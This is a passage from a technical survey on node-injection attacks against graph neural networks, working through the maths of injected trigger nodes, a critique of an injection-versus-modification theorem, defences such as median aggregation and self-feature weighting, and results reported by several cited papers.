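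| Neighbours of u | New nodes needed, neighbours with D = 4 | New edges needed, neighbours with D = 4 | New nodes needed, neighbours with the same degree as u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 15 | 23 | 7 |
| 98 | 70 | 110 | 15 |

The attacker needs about 0.7 new nodes or 1.1 new edges for each of the target's neighbours when those neighbours have few links. If the neighbours are as well connected as the target, the number of new nodes needed grows only with the square root of the target's degree. A hub is therefore much easier to attack when its neighbours are also hubs than when they have few links.

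Limiting feature values alone never makes the one-layer attack impossible. Only the left-hand side of the formula grows with s, so the attack always succeeds with enough nodes. It can fail only if the number of nodes is also limited.

Target nodes in real graphs often need fewer changes than this example suggests. Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 random test nodes on each of four graphs, with full access to the model. Their method raises the limit on edge changes when an attack fails and lowers it when one succeeds, until the limit settles near the minimum. On Cora, changing all 250 predictions took 385 edge changes in total for a linearised GCN, about 1.5 per node, and 330 for an ordinary GCN. On Polblogs, a much denser social network, the linearised model took 3,328, about 13 per node.

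Unlike the attacker in the example, theirs could delete edges as well as add them, could succeed by causing any wrong class, and could search the whole graph for the most damaging papers. The number of changes it needed still rose with the target's degree on Cora and Citeseer, as the formula predicts. However, the relation was loose, and for many nodes the attacker needed fewer changes than half the number of neighbours.

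The number of edges an attack needs also depends on which nodes those edges connect to. The weak attack that Gosch and colleagues ran on Cora-ML needed many more edges, probably because similar nodes bring in few words that favour the other class, so each edge changes the margin only slightly.

### One trigger for many targets

So far the attacker has designed w for one target. Designing it once and attaching a copy to any node would take less work, but a single design generally can't match every target exactly, since 100 targets on Cora give 143,300 equations for the same 1,433 unknowns. For example, matching c requires the features (−2.75, 3.16) for u from the earlier example and (−6.10, 4.47) for a second target with eight neighbours of degree 4, so no single vector works for both.

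The margin constraints are easier to meet. The left-hand side of the inequality, x_w · (W_y − W_k), is the same for every target, and only the threshold differs, so the trigger has to clear just the highest threshold for each rival class. On Cora, this reduces the 600 inequalities for 100 targets to six. In the example, the thresholds are 2.75 and 6.10, and the features (0, 6.2) work for both nodes.

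With no upper limit on the features, such a trigger always exists. If the model puts a clean node c in class y, then y has the highest score, so c's representation satisfies h_c · (W_y − W_k) > 0 for every rival k. If the attacker sets x_w to a positive multiple of h_c, x_w · (W_y − W_k) grows with the multiple and eventually passes every threshold. When the features are word counts, h_c has no negative entries, so neither does the trigger. The argument holds for any number of layers, provided that w is close enough to each target to have a positive influence weight and the classifier adds no constant to the scores.

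If the features have an upper limit, the attacker can attach several copies of the injected node, as many as the hardest target requires. Wang and colleagues similarly compute one list of helpful words and draw the features of all the injected nodes from it. They can do this because their rule for choosing words depends only on the weights of the two classes.

Linking one node to all the targets gives it less weight in each target's one-layer sum than attaching a separate copy to each target would. A node with 99 links has degree 100 instead of 2, so its weight is about seven times smaller.

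### Whether injection always does more harm than modification

The example suggests that adding nodes is more effective than adding edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues claim more generally, in their Theorem 1, that the best injection does at least as much harm as the best modification. The theorem assumes a linearised GNN with fixed weights, a graph without isolated nodes, budgets that are small compared with the graph, and attackers who both play optimally. The injector's budget is no larger than the modifier's, but it limits the number of added nodes, while the modifier's limits the number of changed edges and features. One unit of the injector's budget can therefore add several edges.

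The proof translates every modification into an injected node. For a new edge u–v, the injected node w is linked to both u and v and has a scaled copy of v's features. In the one-layer example, v has features (0, 1), w gets (0, 0.775), and both attacks add 0.2 to the score of y. The injector can then do more damage by raising w's second feature to 1. For deletions and feature changes, the proof links w to u alone. Since a larger budget never hurts an optimal attacker, the theorem follows if every translation works with features in the allowed range.

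For new edges and one layer, the translation does work, but it preserves the prediction only for u. Chen and colleagues define the mapping as preserving the prediction at every node. At v, the edge adds some of u's features, while the injected node adds a scaled copy of v's own features. This difference doesn't matter when u is the only target.

With two layers, an added node whose features stay within the allowed range cannot always copy the effect of an added edge. Suppose all existing nodes in the example have degree 4. To copy the effect of the edge u–v, a node between u and v would need the features (−0.19, 1.07), both outside the range from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues assert that the features stay in range, but the general step of their proof combines the influence of v's neighbours with that of v. Those neighbours strengthen the edge's effect. After the first layer, v still has a score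 of 0.87 for y because of its neighbours in that class, while a new node linked only to u has 0.5. The margins for a single change, with w's features at (0, 1), show the effect.

| Change | Margin of y, two layers |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| New edge from u to v | −0.653 |
| New node linked to u | −0.706 |
| New node linked to u and v | −0.690 |
| New node linked to u and its three neighbours | −0.628 |

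If injected nodes may have at most two links, the single edge does more harm than any single injected node. With four links, injecting a node again does more harm, because w then also reaches u through its neighbours and dilutes the old features there. So whether the theorem holds in this example depends on the limit on links per injected node, which the proof does not account for.

Deletions are a clearer exception, because removing a misleading neighbour can achieve more than diluting its influence. Chen and colleagues argue only by analogy that an injected node can replace a deleted edge. Suppose a one-layer model classifies a paper u with features (0, 1) and two neighbours with features (1, 0). One neighbour has degree 2, so its only link is to u, and the other has degree 3. The old class leads y by 0.742 to 0.333. If the attacker deletes the edge to the first neighbour, the old class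 scores 0.408 and y scores 0.5, so the prediction changes to y. If the attacker instead injects a single node with features between 0 and 1, y stays at least 0.039 behind, whichever of the three papers the node links to.

Both counterexamples depend on the cap on features. Without a cap, one injected node can give u any representation, including whatever a modification would produce, so for a single target the theorem is true and follows almost immediately. With a cap, the theorem is better read as a strong tendency. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on undefended models, injection consistently did more harm than modification, but they also prove that a defender who removes edges between dissimilar nodes can make modification more harmful than injection.

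## When the argument carries over to deep nonlinear networks

In a linearised GCN, one added node w can give the chosen node u any representation, because w's features enter that representation as a single term in a sum. An ordinary GCN applies a ReLU after every layer except the last, so the features no longer enter this way. They first change the hidden states, which are the vectors computed for w, u and nearby nodes after each of these layers. The ReLU leaves no negative entries in the hidden states, which can make it impossible to give u exactly the representation the attacker wants. The attacker can usually still change the prediction if w's features are unrestricted.

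### Where exact matching fails

The argument carries over to a single ReLU layer followed by a classifier. The attacker makes u's weighted sum equal to c's, as before, and equal sums remain equal after the ReLU.

In a two-layer GCN, the vector to match is the input to the last weight matrix, which is a weighted sum of first-layer hidden states. If w is linked only to u, w's features change the hidden states of u and w but not those of u's old neighbours.

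In the earlier example, u and its three neighbours have degree 4 and features (1, 0), while c's representation is (0, 1). If the first weight matrix leaves the features unchanged, the old neighbours contribute 0.653 to the first entry of u's sum. In the linear model, the attacker cancelled this with a feature of −4.19. With a ReLU, a large negative feature can only reduce the first entries of u's and w's own hidden states to zero. The 0.653 remains, so no choice of x_w makes u's representation match c's.

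The same reasoning gives a general condition for an exact match in a two-layer network. A GCN for Cora might have 16 hidden units and 1,433 features, so the attacker can almost certainly control the input from w to each hidden unit separately. Increasing that input can raise the unit's value in u's sum without limit, but no input can lower it below what u's old neighbours contribute. An exact match therefore exists if c's value is at least as large as that contribution in every unit. This is unlikely when u and c belong to different classes, because some units will be active around u and inactive around c.

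The attacker can solve this problem by linking w to u and to all of u's neighbours. Then w can drive a unit to zero in every hidden state that u receives, so each value can be any non-negative number and a match always exists. In the example, the features (−4.24, 5) give u exactly (0, 1).

But the attacker can change the prediction without a match. With one link and the features (−2.75, 3), u's sum is about (0.653, 0.664), so a classifier that picks the larger entry chooses y.

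### A sufficient condition for success

When features are unrestricted, a short argument works for ReLU networks of any depth. Let w have features s·x, where x is a fixed vector and s is a positive number. Multiplying a vector by a positive number before a ReLU has the same effect as multiplying it afterwards. If the layers add no constants, dividing every node's features by s therefore divides all the scores by s and leaves the predictions unchanged. After this division, w has features x, and the features of all other nodes approach zero as s grows.

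In the limit, only w has any features. After the first layer, node j then has the hidden state

ReLU(Â'_jw · x W₁) = Â'_jw · ReLU(x W₁),

because Â'_jw is never negative. The same step works at each later layer. Let g(x) be the scores that the same weight matrices and ReLUs compute from x without a graph. Undoing the division gives, for large s,

scores of u ≈ s · (Â'^L)_uw · g(x).

The factor (Â'^L)_uw is the influence weight from the linear model. If this weight is positive and y has the highest score in g(x), a large enough s makes the model predict y for u.

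One can also work out a value of s that is certain to be enough. Let K be the product of the largest factors by which the weight matrices can lengthen a vector. Since a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, the other nodes can shift u's scores by at most

B = K · (the sum over all other nodes j of (Â'^L)_uj · ‖x_j‖),

where ‖x_j‖ is the length of x_j. The attack must succeed if, for every rival class k,

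s · (Â'^L)_uw · (g_y(x) − g_k(x)) > √2 · B.

In the two-layer example with x = (0, 1) and identity weight matrices, the bound guarantees success for s above 5.9. The attack already succeeds from s ≈ 4.2, so the bound is somewhat higher than necessary. With real weight matrices it could be far too high, because K is calculated as if every layer stretched its input as much as possible.

The GCN also computes the vector g(x) for an unconnected node with features x, since such a node gives weight 1 to itself. An attacker who can query the model can therefore test x by adding an unconnected node. If the layers do add constants, the argument still works because a large s outweighs them, but the attacker should then test a large multiple of x.

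A suitable x always exists for a two-layer GCN if its first weight matrix allows separate control of the hidden units and its last layer adds no constant. The attacker takes a clean node c in class y and picks x so that x's hidden state equals the weighted sum of hidden states that the last weight matrix multiplies for c. Then g(x) equals c's scores. In deeper networks, a suitable x may not exist, because a weighted sum of several hidden states may not be the hidden state of any single x. In either case, g(x) doesn't depend on the target, so the attacker can use the same x for many targets, as in the linear model.

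In the linear model, reversing the sign of a feature change reverses its effect, but this generally doesn't hold with ReLUs. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* computes its attack direction from the linearised model, then tries both signs on the real network and keeps the more damaging one.

The linearised model does not in general give an upper bound on the harm, although the paper also argues that it does because ReLUs never enlarge a difference. Suppose a feature z feeds two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, and the output adds the two units. The linearised output is z − z = 0 for every z, but the ReLU network's output is |z|. An attacker who uses a linearised surrogate could therefore overlook a feature that changes the ReLU network's output.

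### Bounded features, normalisation and attention

The argument works only if s can grow freely, so the most obvious obstacle is a limit on the features, like the one Chen and colleagues set. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of limit. In its sample attack on Cora, the features pass through an arctan normalisation and the attacker must keep them between −0.9 and 0.9. With such a limit, the attacker needs more nodes, as in the linear model. The two-layer example with features between 0 and 1 still takes six nodes, because none of its values are negative and so the ReLUs have no effect.

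Layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each vector to a standard size, also limits the attack. Zheng and colleagues apply it to the input features and after every graph convolution except the last, and find that it can make various models significantly more robust. Normalising the inputs removes s, because s·x and x normalise to the same vector.

If a network normalises only its hidden states, extreme features still help the attacker, but less. Suppose the network in the two-layer example rescales each first-layer hidden state to length 1. With a very large s, the hidden states of both u and w become (0, 1), while those of the old neighbours are (1, 0). In the second layer, u and w have a combined weight of 0.2 + 0.316 = 0.516, which is less than the old neighbours' 0.671, so the attack fails for any s. If the attacker adds a second node with equally extreme features, the weights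 become 0.744 and 0.612, and the attack succeeds.

Attention changes the argument more fundamentally, because the weights depend on the features. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) studies models that compute a score between each node and every other node, then turn the scores into weights with a softmax. In a basic layer, u's score for w is proportional to s. As s grows, a positive score gives w nearly all of u's attention weight, while a negative score makes w's weight shrink exponentially, much faster than the features grow, so w's contribution disappears. The attacker therefore needs an x that makes the score positive and also favours y, and an x that works on one target may have no effect on another.

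This both hinders and helps attackers. Foth and colleagues found that some graph transformers were more fragile than ordinary GNNs. In their node injection experiments, changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. But those models classified whole graphs, and an attack succeeded if it caused any wrong classification, so the result is only weak evidence that an attacker could move one node to a chosen class.

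### The effect of more layers

More layers bring in more of the original graph, which dilutes w's influence. Suppose in the running example every node around u has features (1, 0) and degree 4, and the graph branches outwards without cycles. Let w have features (0, s), and let the weight matrices be identity matrices.

| Layers | Influence weight of w | s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 2.8 |
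| 2 | 0.221 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.202 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 0.163 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 0.086 | 12.1 |

Even with eight layers, the attack needs features only about three times as large as with two. The attacker has an advantage here because w's only neighbour is u, so everything w sends out goes to u.

In a finite graph, the influence weight eventually stops falling. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* shows that the vector with entry √D_j for each node j passes through Â unchanged. In a connected graph, repeated multiplication by Â shrinks everything except this pattern, so with many linear layers

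(Â'^L)_uw → √(D_u · D_w) / (the sum of all degrees),

where the degrees are those after the attack. The version of Cora used by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, so its degrees add up to 12,623 with self-loops. For a target with one old neighbour in a connected graph of that size, w's weight tends to √6/12,626 ≈ 0.0002, compared with 0.340 for two layers.

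This small number gives less protection than one might expect, because the differences between clean nodes also shrink. In the limit, each node's representation is √D_u times a vector that all nodes share, so a linear classifier without bias terms puts every node in the same class. One injected node can change the shared vector, but this changes the prediction for all nodes or for none, so an attacker can't target a single node.

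Practical networks are much shallower than this. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) tried one to six layers in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, and the GCN did best with two on both Cora and Citeseer. A defender who adds layers to dilute w therefore risks losing accuracy on clean nodes.

The dilution also applies only to an attacker who controls a few nodes. If an attacker could change the features of every node in proportion to √D, the change would pass through any number of linear layers without weakening. *A Separation Principle* uses this fact in its strongest attack, although its experiments use only two-layer networks.

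### Influence as a random walk

With ReLUs, the influence of w on u depends on which hidden units are active, so Xu and colleagues estimated its average. They define this influence as the sum of the absolute values of all derivatives of u's final representation with respect to w's features, and divide it by the total over all nodes to get w's share. According to their Theorem 1, if a GCN takes a plain average over each node and its neighbours, w's share is, in expectation, the probability that a random walk from u is at w after L steps. Each step of the walk goes to the current node or one of its neighbours, chosen uniformly at random.

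In the proof, each derivative is a sum over paths through the network. Each path's term is the product of its weights, a factor of 1/D for each node the path leaves, and a factor that is 1 if every ReLU on the path is active and 0 otherwise. If this last factor is 1 with the same probability for every path, one can replace it with that probability. The weights then factor out, and the remaining sum of products of 1/D is the random-walk probability.

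The assumption about the switches is the main weakness, because related nodes in a trained network tend to activate the same units, and an attacker chooses x_w to activate some units and silence others. The theorem also concerns derivatives, which describe the effect of small changes, but an injected node can have large features. The proof has a gap too, because it averages signed derivatives, which can cancel, while influence is defined using absolute values. Nevertheless, Xu and colleagues found that heat maps of influence in trained GCNs looked similar to those of random walks.

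The paper adds that the standard GCN gives nearly the same result, especially if the two nodes have similar degrees. But an injected node usually has a much lower degree than its target. In the linearised GCN, its influence weight is the walk probability times √(D_u/D_w). In the running example, the two-step probability is 0.14 and the factor is 1.58, which gives the same 0.221 as before. For a target with degree 100 and a new node with one link, the factor is about 7.

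A worst-case bound needs no assumption about the switches. In any ReLU GCN, raising w's features from zero to x_w changes u's scores by at most K · (Â'^L)_uw · ‖x_w‖, with K as above. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) reviews similar bounds on derivatives, which researchers use to study how information from distant nodes gets lost. These bounds depend on both the model's design and the graph's shape, and wider models can let more information through. Under the first bound, a small influence weight limits the damage an attacker can do if the features and the weight matrices are also limited.

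In the random-walk picture, how much a target benefits from depth should also depend on its position in the graph. Xu and colleagues point out that a walk starting in a densely connected core spreads over almost the whole core within a few steps, while one starting in a tree-like region stays near its start for much longer. Extra layers should therefore dilute w faster for a target in the core than for one in a tree-like region.

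Some architectures add depth without much dilution. Xu and colleagues' own model, the jumping knowledge network, passes every layer's output to the final layer. On Cora, its best version had six layers and an accuracy of 89.6%, against 88.2% for the two-layer GCN. Its classifier can use the first layer's output, where w has its largest weight, so six layers may not protect u as they would in a plain GCN.

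*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) notes that there has been limited progress in understanding the robustness of GNNs theoretically, despite a large amount of experimental work.

### Replacing the average with a median

The scaling argument works because a single value, if it can grow without limit, can move a sum or mean arbitrarily far. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, proposed changing the aggregation. Statisticians measure how robust a mean or median is by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of inputs that, if corrupted, can move the result arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is 1/n for the mean of n values and about one half for the median.

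Suppose a layer takes the median of each feature separately over u, its three old neighbours and w. In the running example, the first feature is 1 four times and the second is 0 four times, so the median is (1, 0) whatever features w has. More generally, *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) points out that the median stays within the range of the clean values as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the inputs.

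A median is awkward to train, so Geisler and colleagues designed a smooth substitute, the Soft Medoid. It multiplies the weight of each input i by a factor proportional to

exp(−(1/T) · the sum over inputs j of a_j · ‖x_j − x_i‖),

where a_j is the ordinary GCN weight of input j and T is a constant. The sum measures how far i lies from all the other inputs. As w moves away from the clean nodes, its factor shrinks exponentially while its features grow only linearly, so its contribution vanishes. This works as long as the injected nodes have less total GCN weight than the clean ones.

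In the one-layer example, a single injected node has weight 0.316 against 0.871 for the clean nodes, so the Soft Medoid's guarantee holds. With three injected nodes, the weights are 0.802 and 0.710, and the guarantee no longer holds. Against a plain GCN, the attacker also needs three nodes if they have ordinary-looking features (0, 1). In this example, then, robust aggregation keeps the attacker from benefiting from extreme features but not from adding more nodes. A target u with a single neighbour of degree 4 is even easier to attack, because two injected nodes outweigh u and that neighbour by 0.707 to 0.5.

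The breakdown point is also a weak guarantee because it ensures only that the attacker cannot move the result infinitely far, and a small move can be enough to change a prediction. Geisler and colleagues did not derive how far the result can move. In their experiments, the Soft Medoid improved robustness to changes in the graph's edges by a factor of 3 on Cora-ML and 5.5 on Citeseer.

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested several defences against attacks designed for each one. Three of them, including one based on a soft median, did clearly better than the rest. But as the attacker changed more edges, all three came to do worse than an ordinary neural network that ignores the graph.

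They trace the decline to the penalty that the three methods place on differences between neighbours. A GCN penalises the square of the distance, so each neighbour pulls on u in proportion to its distance. The median-like methods penalise the distance itself, so every neighbour pulls with the same strength however far away it is. Moving an outlier further away then doesn't increase its pull, but each added neighbour still pulls u a little, and the pulls add up.

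Hou and colleagues therefore use a penalty whose pull weakens with distance and disappears beyond a threshold. A node with extreme features then has no effect. An attacker can still place w inside the threshold, where it pulls on u, so injected nodes that resemble real neighbours remain a problem.

### A separate weight for the node's own features

In a GCN, the weight of u's own features falls each time the attacker adds a link. A model can instead fix that weight or learn it separately. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) recommended keeping a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' vectors in graphs where connected nodes tend to differ. Zhu and colleagues argued that the same design should help against attacks, because an attacker who changes only edges cannot alter u's own features.

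The proof of this is for a two-layer linear model in which each layer computes α times the node's own vector plus 1 − α times the average of its neighbours' vectors. If the graph is homophilous and α is larger than the node's weight in a joint average of itself and its neighbours, a single harmful edge change raises the attacker's objective by less than it would in a model whose layers use the joint average. The proof assumes that nodes near the target all have the same degree and the same mix of neighbours, and it does not cover injected nodes.

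In the running example, with one layer and injected nodes at (0, 1), the joint average changes class after five injections. Giving u's own features a weight of α = 0.3 raises this to eight, and with α = 0.5 no number of injections is enough, because the neighbours together can never outweigh u. With L such layers, u's own features keep a weight of at least α^L, so the protection weakens with depth unless α is close to 1.

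This protection also depends on limiting the size of feature values. With α = 0.5, a single injected node has weight 0.125, and giving it the features (0, 7.1) is enough to change the prediction. Several GNNs instead store the node's own vector and its neighbours' average side by side. This rules out an exact match of the full input, but extreme values in the neighbours' half can still determine the scores.

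Zhu and colleagues also tested the idea on trained models. For each target, the attacker could change as many edges as the target had neighbours, and they then trained the model on the attacked graph. The table gives accuracy on the targeted nodes of Cora.

| Model | Separates own features | Clean graph | Attacked graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No | 82.8% | 18.3% |
| GAT | No | 84.4% | 13.9% |
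| GPR-GNN | Yes | 82.2% | 21.7% |
| FAGCN | Yes | 83.3% | 26.1% |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 82.2% | 36.7% |
| H2GCN | Yes | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| CPGNN | Yes | 81.7% | 47.2% |
| APPNP | Yes | 72.2% | 58.3% |

Every model with the design did better under attack than the two without it, but their advantage over the GCN ranged from 3 to 40 percentage points. The models differ in many other ways, so the design may not account for all of that advantage. APPNP held up best but was about ten points less accurate than the GCN on the clean graph. On Citeseer, an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges beat all the GNNs under attack.

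Separating a node's own features doesn't always improve accuracy either. When *Neighbourhood Transformer* (2026) added the separation to a model that already treats nodes differently depending on their distance, performance fell on eight of ten graphs. That experiment did not include attacks.

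## Experiments on trained models left unchanged

Evasion attacks are the most direct test of what added nodes can do. The model was trained on clean data and can't have learned to respond to the added nodes, so any change in its prediction comes from adding them.

### One trigger node for every target

Chen, Peng and colleagues built such an attack from the linearised GCN and called it a backdoor, although it changes no weights. The attacker links one new node w to the target u and switches on up to q of w's binary features. The same w has to work for every target. It can't match many targets exactly, but it can give y a positive margin at all of them.

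The method has three steps:

1. Collapse the weight matrices into the single matrix W of the linearised GCN, which has a row for each feature and a column for each class.
2. For each feature i, add up y's lead over every class k: g_i = Σ_k (W_iy − W_ik). This is the number of classes times the gap between W_iy and the feature's average weight.
3. Switch on the q features with the largest g_i.

The ranking is the same for every target. The features of w add a · x_w · g to the sum of y's margins at u, where a is the influence weight and g is the list of all the g_i. The rest of that sum doesn't depend on x_w. Although a differs between targets, it is always positive and scales every feature's contribution equally, so their order doesn't change. The attacker therefore needs the model's weights to compute the ranking, but not the graph or any node's features.

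The attack succeeds only if y scores higher than every other class, but the sum of the margins can grow without that happening. Suppose one word adds 1 to the scores of both y and the old class and subtracts 2 from the score of a third class. A second word adds 1 to y's score and leaves the others unchanged. The first word has the larger total, 3 against 2, but it leaves the old class as far ahead of y as before. An attacker who can use only one word would pick the first and fail, while the second might have worked. Ranking words only by how much they raise y's score relative to the old class's would avoid this mistake, but the attacker would then need a different trigger for each old class.

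The shortcut works well in practice. Chen and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs on Cora, PubMed and two social networks, BlogCatalog and Flickr. They used 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and averaged the results over five runs. This Flickr graph has 7,575 nodes and nine classes, and is different from the one described earlier. The table gives the share of nodes whose prediction changed to the target class, from the hardest class to the easiest.

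| Dataset | Features available | Smaller budget q | Success by class | Larger budget q | Success by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | 50 | 65–97% | 200 | 94–100% |
| PubMed | 500 | 1 | 73–89% | 10 | 98–100% |
| Flickr | 12,047 | 50 | 89–97% | 200 | 98–100% |
| BlogCatalog | 8,189 | 200 | 82–95% | 400 | 93–99% |

The spread between classes is widest on Cora. Chen and colleagues suggest that success depends partly on how strongly the features correlate with the labels. When a class has few distinctive words, the attacker has fewer useful features to exploit.

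They also adapted three gradient methods, which use the real network with its ReLUs. The simplest starts from an empty trigger. It computes how each feature would affect the attack's loss, switches on the most promising one, and repeats this q times. The second lets features take values between 0 and 1, follows the gradient for 100 steps, then samples 20 sets of 0s and 1s and keeps the best. The third averages the gradients along a straight line from an empty trigger to a full one.

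The linear ranking almost matched the best of these. With 50 features on Cora, it was at most three percentage points behind the greedy method for any class, and it did at least as well as the third method for all seven classes. It was also about 800 times faster than the greedy method with 200 features. For a two-layer GCN and a trigger with one link, ignoring the ReLUs therefore weakens the attack very little.

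Two further results fit the linear formulas. When Chen and colleagues sorted the nodes into four equal groups by degree, the higher-degree groups needed more trigger features. Linking the trigger to more nodes made it more effective. The table compares a trigger linked only to the target with one linked to the target and its neighbours, for the six target classes they report.

| Dataset | Linked to target only | Linked to target and neighbours |
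|---|---|---|
| Cora | 46–60% | 66–87% |
| Flickr | 73–87% | 84–98% |
| BlogCatalog | 62–94% | 90–100% |

As in the two-layer linear example, w then also reaches u through its neighbours. Chen and colleagues don't state how many features these triggers had, but the lower success with a single link suggests fewer than in the main experiment, so only the comparison between the columns is informative. They also say that a trigger linked only to the neighbours can work, as the linear model predicts, but they report no separate figures.

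A trigger with 200 words might look odd next to real papers. Chen and colleagues found that a trigger with as many features as the average node was enough to change most predictions. They then allowed only words that occur somewhere in the graph alongside one of the target's own words, and the attack succeeded almost as often. This restriction probably doesn't exclude much, because Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Intruding with Words* that about 97% of word pairs in their version of Cora occur together. The restriction also depends on the target's words, so the trigger can differ between targets.

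The attack is weaker without the victim model's weights. To test this, the attacker trained a surrogate on the same dataset, but with different initial weights, data split and number of layers. With 50 features on Cora, the linear method succeeded on 45–92% of nodes, depending on the class, down from 59–97% with the true weights. With 200 features on BlogCatalog, its success rate fell from 84–95% to 44–75%.

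### Working through existing nodes

An attacker may be able to link the target only to existing nodes, such as accounts or papers. In *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network*, Dai, Zhu and Luo (2020) studied an attacker who controls a few existing "attack nodes" of class y. The attacker connects two fake nodes to each attack node and designs the fake nodes' features once. Linking any target to the attack nodes should then make the GCN predict class y for it. The fake nodes are two steps from the target, so a two-layer GCN carries their features to it through the attack nodes.

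The attacker needs the trained model to compute gradients. They pick 20 nodes from other classes, connect each in turn to the attack nodes, and find the one fake-node feature that would help most across all 20. They switch that feature on and repeat, up to 25 times in total.

With three attack nodes and six fake nodes, the attack succeeded on an average of 83% of victims across Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. Nodes that truly belonged to class y didn't count as victims. The result again depended heavily on the class.

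| Dataset | One attack node | Three attack nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13–70% | 55–95% |
| Citeseer | 17–98% | 58–100% |
| PubMed | 60–90% | 86–98% |

A fake node has much less influence on the victim from two steps away than when linked directly to it. In a linearised two-layer GCN where the victim and the attack nodes each start with three neighbours, each fake node has an influence weight of 1/7 × 1/√14 ≈ 0.038 after the attack. All six fake nodes together have a weight of 0.229, about the same as the 0.221 of one fake node linked directly to the victim.

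The attack nodes are real members of class y, so their own features already favour it. In the earlier one-layer example, links to three such papers, without any fakes, were enough to change the class of a target with one neighbour. Dai, Zhu and Luo varied the number of attack nodes but did not test them without their fakes. Their experiment therefore shows that the combination works, but not how much of the 83% comes from the injected features.

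### One node for one target

Other work tests whether injecting a single node can make the model misclassify a target node, regardless of which wrong class it predicts. This is easier than forcing a chosen class, because the attacker can push each target towards whichever wrong class is nearest.

*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* allows one new node and one new edge per target. Its first method, OPTI, uses gradient descent on a surrogate GNN to reduce the margin of the true class over the highest-scoring other class. Words and edges can only be present or absent, so OPTI selects them with a sampling technique that lets gradients pass through.

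With OPTI, the GCN misclassified 100% of nodes on a sample of the social network Reddit, 98.6% on a sample of Amazon products and 95.0% on Citeseer. These figures include nodes that the GCN gets wrong without any attack, about 8%, 21% and 22% of the test nodes respectively. On Citeseer, the fake paper could have as many words as the longest real one. Limiting it to the average number lowered the rate to 87.0%.

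OPTI has to start over for each target, so the paper also introduces G-NIA, a neural network trained to produce the injected node in one pass. Its inputs include the target's representation and two columns of the collapsed weight matrix W, one for the true class and one for the most likely wrong class. G-NIA is about 500 times faster than OPTI and almost as effective, at 99.9% on Reddit and 98.8% on the product graph.

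Another experiment separated the effect of well-chosen features from the effect of having a new neighbour. The attacker had to make a GCN misclassify three nearby targets by injecting one node, which could have several links. For comparison, the experimenters gave the injected node the features of a random real node from the class that the model was most likely to confuse with the true one.

| Misclassified nodes | Reddit | Amazon products | Citeseer |
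|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.9% | 16.3% | 19.7% |
| Features copied from a real node of the likeliest wrong class | 6.4% | 24.1% | 18.2% |
| Features designed by G-NIA | 92.6% | 95.4% | 63.5% |

An ordinary node from another class barely changes the prediction, so almost all of the effect comes from how the attacker designs the features. The difference between ordinary and designed nodes is largest on the two graphs with continuous features. There the attacker may set each entry anywhere between the smallest and largest existing values. Setting every entry to an extreme keeps each one within the existing range, but can make the whole vector far larger than that of any real node. The attacker cannot do this on Citeseer, where a fake paper may contain only a limited number of words.

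The same contrast appears when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. The paper's injected nodes were designed against a GCN and tested on two other models: GAT, which weights neighbours by attention, and APPNP, which spreads predictions over many steps. Under G-NIA, both models still misclassified at least 94.6% of target nodes on Reddit and the product graph. On Citeseer, GAT misclassified only 36.5% and APPNP 28.9%, compared with 21.1% and 19.9% before the attack. The linearised attack of Wang and colleagues did slightly better there, at 38.6% and 30.1%.

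### Attackers who see only the scores

Some attackers can't train a good surrogate but can submit a modified graph and read the model's predicted probabilities. Lan and Yuan (2026) designed the attack TIRBA for this case in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*. The attacker doesn't know the victim model's architecture, weights, gradients or training data, but can see the graph around the target and the features of some other nodes.

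TIRBA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. Each action creates the features of one new node and links the node to the target. The reward is the rise in the model's loss on its original prediction, so the attacker doesn't need the true label. Searching thousands of features without guidance would be slow, so TIRBA steers the search towards the average features of accessible nodes assigned to the second most probable class for the target. Of the components Lan and Yuan removed one at a time in tests on Cora and Citeseer, this guidance mattered most.

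The table gives the share of nodes that a GCN misclassified, with one injected node and one edge per target.

| Dataset | No attack | Random injection | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.8% | 23.7% | 63.8% |
| Citeseer | 31.6% | 37.0% | 74.0% |
| Cora-ML | 21.5% | 22.8% | 58.9% |
| PubMed | 23.7% | 62.8% | 88.8% |

On Cora, predictions changed from right to wrong for at least 44% of nodes, more than half of those the model had classified correctly. Results on three other architectures were broadly similar, although GAT held up better on Cora and Cora-ML, at 51.1% and 47.0%. Lan and Yuan don't state how many queries each attack used, so it is hard to judge how practical the attack would be against a service that limits or logs queries.

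PubMed is the exception because random injection already misleads the GCN there in most cases, so TIRBA contributes much less to the high final figure. This may be because the standard PubMed features are word-frequency scores, mostly small fractions, while TIRBA's can be close to 1. An injected node with a few such large values would stand out even if they were poorly chosen. The same difference in scale could explain how the trigger of Chen, Peng and colleagues succeeded on most of PubMed with a single feature, unless they first converted the data to 0s and 1s.

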